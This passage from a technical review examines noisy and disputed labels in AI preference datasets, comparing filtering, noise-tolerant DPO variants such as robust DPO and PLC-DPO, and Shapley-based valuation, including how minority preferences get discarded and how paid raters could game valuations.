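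Fujisawa and colleagues estimate that about 25% of Anthropic's HH dataset is noisy. Wang and colleagues also found a negative average reward gap for about 25% of HH comparisons. Both figures measure disagreement between the labels and models trained on them, so neither is a count of human-confirmed errors.

The estimated share of wrong labels also depends on γ. When the researchers flipped 40% of the labels in a set of film-review comparisons, the estimate was 24% with γ = 2 and 41% with γ = 6. With γ = 2, the estimate was accurate when up to about 20% of the labels were wrong. On a cleaner version of the HH data with deliberately flipped labels, both the estimates and the detection of errors were nearly perfect.

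They removed the flagged comparisons from the original HH data and retrained a small model, Phi-2, with several loss functions. GPT-4 preferred the model's answers more often after cleaning with every loss function. The paper plots these gains without giving the numbers, and the main experiment has no control in which comparisons were removed at random. Many of the removed comparisons involved harmful requests where both responses gave the requested information, so they may have been poor training examples whichever response the rater chose.

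### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

Noise-tolerant losses keep all the comparisons but reduce the effect of wrong labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends robust DPO when the developer knows the error rate ε. It combines the DPO losses for the recorded label and its opposite:

robust loss = [(1 − ε) × loss(recorded label) − ε × loss(opposite label)] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose A is the better response and the model scores it one point above B. As calculated earlier, the ordinary loss is 0.31 for the label A and 1.31 for the label B. If 20% of labels are wrong, the robust loss is −0.02 for the label A and 1.65 for the label B. The average robust loss is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss for the correct label. The effects of random flips therefore cancel out over many comparisons.

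The correction works only on average and assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. It also adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to every label's weight in the gradient, or a third when ε is 0.2. A label that the model strongly contradicts then has a weight of about 1.33 instead of 1, so a single wrong label can harm the model more than in ordinary DPO.

In practice, robust DPO has done poorly. In Yeh and Li's tests without data cleaning, its average score was lower than ordinary DPO's on all four datasets, for example 4.24 against 6.00 on HH. Fujisawa and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a multilingual dataset and trained an eight-billion-parameter model on it. GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to the reference responses 57.4% of the time with robust DPO, 58.0% with ordinary DPO and 63.1% with Hölder-DPO.

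*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), a newer method, adjusts each comparison separately. It compares the model's current margin for the recorded choice with the recent average margin. A margin well above average counts as evidence that the label is right, one well below average suggests that it is reversed, and one near average suggests a tie. Based on that evidence, the loss mixes following the label, reversing it and pushing the margin towards zero. Training starts with ordinary DPO, because the margins carry little information at first.

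Across 57 combinations of dataset, base model and test set, PLC-DPO had an average win rate of 60.5% against ordinary DPO, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. A reward model judged the responses. In a smaller check with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, PLC-DPO won 57% of the time on one set of prompts and 61% on another.

Cho and colleagues also left out parts of the method to see which ones mattered. These are average win rates for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four test sets, chosen because they showed the clearest differences:

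| Version | Win rate against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|
| Full method | 59.0% |
| Without the tie option | 57.6% |
| Down-weighting only | 53.4% |
| Without the flip option | 51.6% |
| Without the gradual start | 48.9% |

Most of PLC-DPO's gain comes from being able to reverse labels, whereas flipping usually hurt in PrefCleanBench. Unlike the flipping in PrefCleanBench, PLC-DPO flips labels softly and can revise those flips as training continues. Its starting models had also been trained on separate conversations, so a mistaken flip didn't give them a bad response to imitate.

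The tie option becomes more useful when the data contain more ties. When Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the UltraFeedback comparisons with pairs of equally rated responses, PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO trained on the same data was 68.5%. They also trained PLC-DPO with 5 to 30% of the labels flipped. Its win rate against DPO trained on the unflipped data stayed between 62 and 71%, but the test had only 80 prompts.

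The PLC-DPO paper argues that filtering wastes the information in a reversed comparison. That is reasonable if only the label is wrong. But the paper doesn't test PLC-DPO against ordinary DPO trained with the same suspect comparisons removed, so its results don't show that correction during training is better than removal.

### When to remove and when to use a tolerant loss

The most direct test favours removal. Fujisawa and colleagues found that ordinary DPO on the cleaned HH data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data. The result comes from only one dataset and one small model, and they used Hölder-DPO itself to choose which comparisons to remove.

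Removing a comparison makes most sense when the whole comparison is poor, for example because the prompt is vague or both responses are harmful. A model trained with a noise-tolerant loss still learns from such a comparison if the model's own ranking of the responses matches the label.

A tolerant loss is the better choice when errors are mostly random and the developer has no reliable filter. It also keeps rare requests and unusual tastes in the data, though it may give them little weight. In the experiments by Wang, Liu and colleagues described earlier, such a loss prevented most of the damage from randomly flipped labels.

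Neither Hölder-DPO nor PLC-DPO can be expected to correct a bias that most raters share. Both rely on the trained model's predictions, so if the model has learned to score long answers higher, both methods will treat labels that favour short ones as suspect. A filter can help only if it uses other information, such as carefully chosen reference comparisons or reward models without the same bias.

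Developers can also combine data cleaning with robust DPO. In PrefCleanBench, removing comparisons by majority vote raised robust DPO's average score on all four datasets. Even with this cleaning, robust DPO scored lower than ordinary DPO trained on the uncleaned data.

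## How the reference labels decide what counts as an error

A Data Shapley value measures how much an example helps a model reproduce the reference labels. If a comparison has a low value because of its label, that label conflicts with the reference labels for similar cases. The conflict shows a mistake only if the reference labels are right and the question has one right answer. Many questions put to raters, such as how long an answer should be, have no single right answer.

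### Seven raters against three

Suppose ten raters each compare a short answer with an equally accurate long one. Seven sincerely prefer the short answer and three the long one. The model predicts whichever choice is more common in its training data. If there is a tie or no data, it guesses at random and is right half the time.

Adding a comparison changes the model's accuracy only when it makes or breaks a tie. If the short answer wins every comparison in the reference set, a training comparison won by the long answer lowers accuracy by 0.5 each time it does so. This happens in 31% of random orders, so the comparison's Shapley value is −0.156. The other values follow in the same way, or by additivity where the reference set is mixed:

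| Reference set | Value of each comparison won by the short answer | Value of each comparison won by the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only raters who prefer short answers | 0.138 | −0.156 |
| Only raters who prefer long answers | −0.138 | 0.156 |
| 70% prefer short, 30% prefer long | 0.055 | −0.062 |
| Half and half | 0 | 0 |

The minority's choices get negative values even when the reference set represents the raters perfectly. A developer who removed every comparison with a negative value would delete all three of those choices, although no rater made a mistake.

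A reward model trained on all ten comparisons would give the short answer a probability of 0.7, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.85. After the removal, the seven remaining labels all favour the short answer, so training keeps widening the gap until the developer stops it. If training stops when the gap reaches 3, the probability is 0.95.

The effect on the language model depends on β, the strength of the penalty that keeps it close to its starting point. In RLHF, the ideal model multiplies the starting odds of a short answer by exp(gap/β). Suppose the starting model writes short and long answers equally often. With β = 1, the ideal model would write short answers 70% of the time before the removal and 95% after. With β = 0.1, it would write them more than 99.9% of the time in both cases.

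With a weak penalty, then, ordinary training already ignores the minority, so cleaning makes little difference to the answers. But cleaning also removes the information a developer would need to improve them. If the people who like long answers mostly ask about medical research, a reward model could learn to favour detail on those questions from the full data, but not from the cleaned data.

The majority's choice also isn't always best on average, because a comparison doesn't record how strongly the rater prefers one answer. If 70 people each gain one unit of satisfaction from a short answer and 30 each gain three from a long one, long answers give more total satisfaction, 90 units against 70. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that standard methods assume one shared set of preferences, so it isn't clear that they satisfy diverse users even on average.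 Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, analyse RLHF with a cap on rewards and reach a more favourable view.

### Five stars from users, fewer from experts

The same problem arises with Alexa conversations that users gave five stars but an expert rated lower. CMADE used expert judgements as its reference labels, so it tended to remove high ratings near conversations the experts disliked.

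The best argument for keeping those ratings is that the users and the experts answered different questions. Each group judged whether its own members would want to talk to the chatbot again, so both can be right about the same conversation. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) warns that when the people who will use a system don't help judge its quality, developers get models that look technically better but serve those people less well. It also describes cleaning after annotation as a second stage where some people's views can be lost.

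The best argument for the experts' labels is that a developer needs a standard, and a sincere label can fail to meet it. A user may say "five" out of politeness or to end the call, while the experts read both transcripts and largely agreed with each other. Users also can't always judge what matters. If a user sincerely prefers a fluent answer that contains a false claim, a developer who wants accuracy should correct that label.

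The choice of reference labels depends on what the model is for. Expert labels are the better reference for factual accuracy or for following a written policy. A record of which users came back would be the best reference for a model that predicts whether users will return.

### Separating mistakes from disagreement

Much of the disagreement in preference data seems to be legitimate. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which raters disagreed on over 30% of examples and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure annotation errors. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines 100 disagreements from each dataset and finds that people often differ over how to format an answer, or whether and how to refuse a request. Identifying the causes also takes judgement, since the researchers' agreement on them was only about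 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians which of three responses to a prompt were acceptable. Their example of a question with two right answers is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when the larger federation formed. Three people judged each of the 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of the three people. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting that share at random would have produced about the same figure, 80%. People can also accept two answers and still prefer one.

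Asking people to review their own labels can identify mistakes without deciding who is right. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The annotators wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged everyone's reasons, including their own, without names attached. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own reason for it. By this test, 129 of 878 labels were errors.

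The researchers then tested how well different methods ranked those errors. Average precision is 100% if every error comes first:

| Ranking method | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Random | 14.7% |
| Low average probability of the label during training | 22.8% |
| GPT-4, shown the annotators' reasons | 31.3% |
| Few annotators chose the label | 40.8% |
| Other annotators rejected the reasons | 46.5% |
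| Few annotators chose the label, with ties broken by training probability | 50.4% |

The detector based on training probabilities was only slightly better than chance on its own, although similar methods find planted errors well. It had only 500 sentence pairs to learn from, and the researchers had chosen pairs on which people tend to disagree. Data Shapley wasn't tested, but it would also have trouble separating errors from defensible minority labels, because both conflict with the labels of neighbouring examples.

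Annotators reviewing their own labels may have dropped a defensible one after reading other people's reasons. People may also defend labels they never gave, as many did when Wu secretly swapped their choices.

### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Ghafouri, Choi, Dey and Ferrara argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should first ask whether a label expresses any preference. Their clearest evidence comes from PRISM, where some people rated an identical reply more than once. One person scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers found 44 such cases with a difference of at least 15 points, and judged that 25 of them involved no real preference to measure. These labels are noisy by any standard, but the cases were chosen for their inconsistency, so they can't show how common the problem is.

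Ghafouri and colleagues' finding about majority votes, mentioned at the start, uses different data, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm. For each rater, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance expected for a random group of that person's ratings. They took a low ratio to mean that the person rated consistently.

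The researchers split the raters at the median for consistency, and the more consistent half rated harm 13 points higher on average. They then repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took a majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for harmful. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of requests.

The paper's appendix gives a smaller number than the headline figure. Compared with the labels drawn from all the raters, 17 labels flipped when only the consistent half voted, and 11 flipped when only the inconsistent half did. If the test used all 150 requests, 17 flips is 11% and the two counts together are 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine them.

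Either figure shows that a majority label can depend on who votes, but not that the excluded raters were wrong. The ratio measures how much people's ratings vary across different requests on one theme, not whether they give the same answer twice. Li and colleagues had deliberately written requests at many levels of harm, so a careful rater who distinguishes a mild request about self-harm from a dangerous one could look less consistent than someone who rates both at 95.

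The share of flipped labels would probably be lower in ordinary data, because Li and colleagues aimed for 64% of the requests to be near the middle of the harm range, where a few votes decide the result. Dropping a random half of the raters would also flip some labels, but the paper doesn't report how many. Since the excluded raters were more permissive, the filter also makes the standard stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

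Filters that remove unusual raters can also remove the wrong people. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested several on two datasets in which earlier quality checks had identified the careless or dishonest raters. The filters often removed genuine raters who disagreed with the others. Once they removed more than about 5% of raters, the average labels moved away from those of the genuine raters. Most of the careless or dishonest raters gave ratings similar to everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer rather than choose at random.

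### Noisy, biased and small reference sets

When a label has two options and accuracy is the measure, flipping a reference label reverses the sign of every training example's value for that reference example. Because values add across reference examples, getting a share e of the reference labels wrong at random multiplies the values by 1 − 2e on average. With 20% errors, they fall to 60% of the size they would have with correct labels. Their order stays the same on average, but small values become harder to distinguish from sampling noise.

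A shared bias does more damage. Suppose the reference set's raters wrongly chose the longer answer in 60% of comparisons of a certain kind. The factor is then 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2, so correct training labels of that kind get negative values and wrong ones get positive values. More reference examples from the same raters would only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

Errors in the reference examples' inputs also affect Shapley values. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) added random noise to the features of reference examples and recalculated nearest-neighbour Shapley values. The values moved towards zero and fewer were positive, because the altered reference examples had different neighbours. A developer who removes everything below zero would therefore discard more data, even though the training set had not changed. Shen and colleagues propose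 a correction, but it needs statistics from the clean reference set, and a developer who has that set could calculate the values from it directly.

A small reference set can misrepresent the raters by chance. If a developer draws ten comparisons from the 70/30 population, there is a 5% chance that most favour long answers, which would reverse all the signs in the example, and a 10% chance of a tie, which would make every value zero. With 50 comparisons, the chance of either is below 1%. But a suspect label's value depends mostly on the reference examples similar to it, so even several hundred comparisons can be too few for rare requests.

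### Contributors who game the values

If a developer pays raters according to their Shapley values, raters can earn more by guessing the reference labels than by reporting their own preferences. In the 70/30 example, a rater who likes long answers could turn a negative value into a positive one by choosing the short answer. The labels would then look cleaner but contain less information about what people want.

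Contributors can also raise their total value by copying data. Suppose two raters submit the same useful comparison, and the copies are worth 0.06 together, so each rater gets 0.03. If one of them submits it again from a second account, each of the three copies gets 0.02, and that rater collects 0.04. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) describes a related trick, in which a company raises its total value by splitting its data among shell companies. It proposes valuing a group as the sum of its members' individual values, so that splitting gains nothing. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) treats identical or very similar data as one unit. With preference comparisons, this could also merge the honest votes of two people who happened to agree.

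*Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) shows that participants who keep their own data can raise the value assigned to it by misreporting the data when the developer retrains on subsets. Raters can't do this once they have handed over their labels. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024) reports other attacks that inflated payments by 185% to 643% in image and text tasks.

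### Possible remedies

A developer can keep a separate reference set for each group whose preferences matter and compare the values each set gives a label. A label that scores badly under every set is probably a mistake, while one that scores well under only one group's set is more likely to reflect that group's taste. This takes little extra computation for methods that already produce a value for each reference example, but the developer has to choose the groups and collect trusted labels from each. The method also misses some accidental labels. If the majority prefers short answers and someone who likes long ones clicks on the short one by accident, the majority's reference set will give that label a good score.

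*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains a reward model for a minority group on only the comparisons that a cleaning filter would remove, those where the group's labels conflict with a general reward model. These make up a third to a half of the data. Selecting them raises the share of labelling errors as well as the share of real differences. Suppose the group truly differs from the majority on 30% of comparisons, 10% of its labels are random errors, and the general model predicts the majority's choices perfectly. The method would keep 34% of the comparisons, and 21% of those would be errors.

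Models of individual raters can catch accidental errors that group reference sets miss, because they compare a label with the same person's other choices. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) reviews such models and distinguishes systematic variation between people, which a model can learn, from random variation. Li and colleagues found that personalised models predicted harm ratings better. These models need many labels from each person, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that datasets don't reliably include rater identities. A model of an individual rater would also learn that person's consistent bias as if it were a preference.

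Human review works better when reviewers can see why someone chose a label. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) removed more than 350 raters based on attention tests and the quality of their written reasons, not on whether they agreed with reference labels. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a narrower rule. It removes a comparison when the quality labels contradict the recorded choice, such as "normal" for the preferred response and "good" for the rejected one, but keeps disagreements of taste.

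Asking annotators the same question more than once can reveal noise without reference labels. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 annotation project would cost $250. Repeats identify people who answer at random, but not people who consistently apply the wrong standard.

Some valuation methods work without a trusted reference set. According to *Data Distribution Valuation* (2024), several build a reference by pooling the data from all contributors. Others use none and can give counter-intuitive values when the contributors' data differ. Pooling can work well when most of the data is good. In *Data Distribution Valuation Using Generalized Bayesian Inference* (2026), values for whole datasets of CIFAR-10 photographs had a correlation of 0.87 with test accuracy when the pooled data was the reference. But pooling means that data is judged by how well it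 fits the majority. With the ten raters above, it would produce the 70/30 reference set, under which all three minority comparisons have negative values. Hölder-DPO, described earlier, has a similar limitation.
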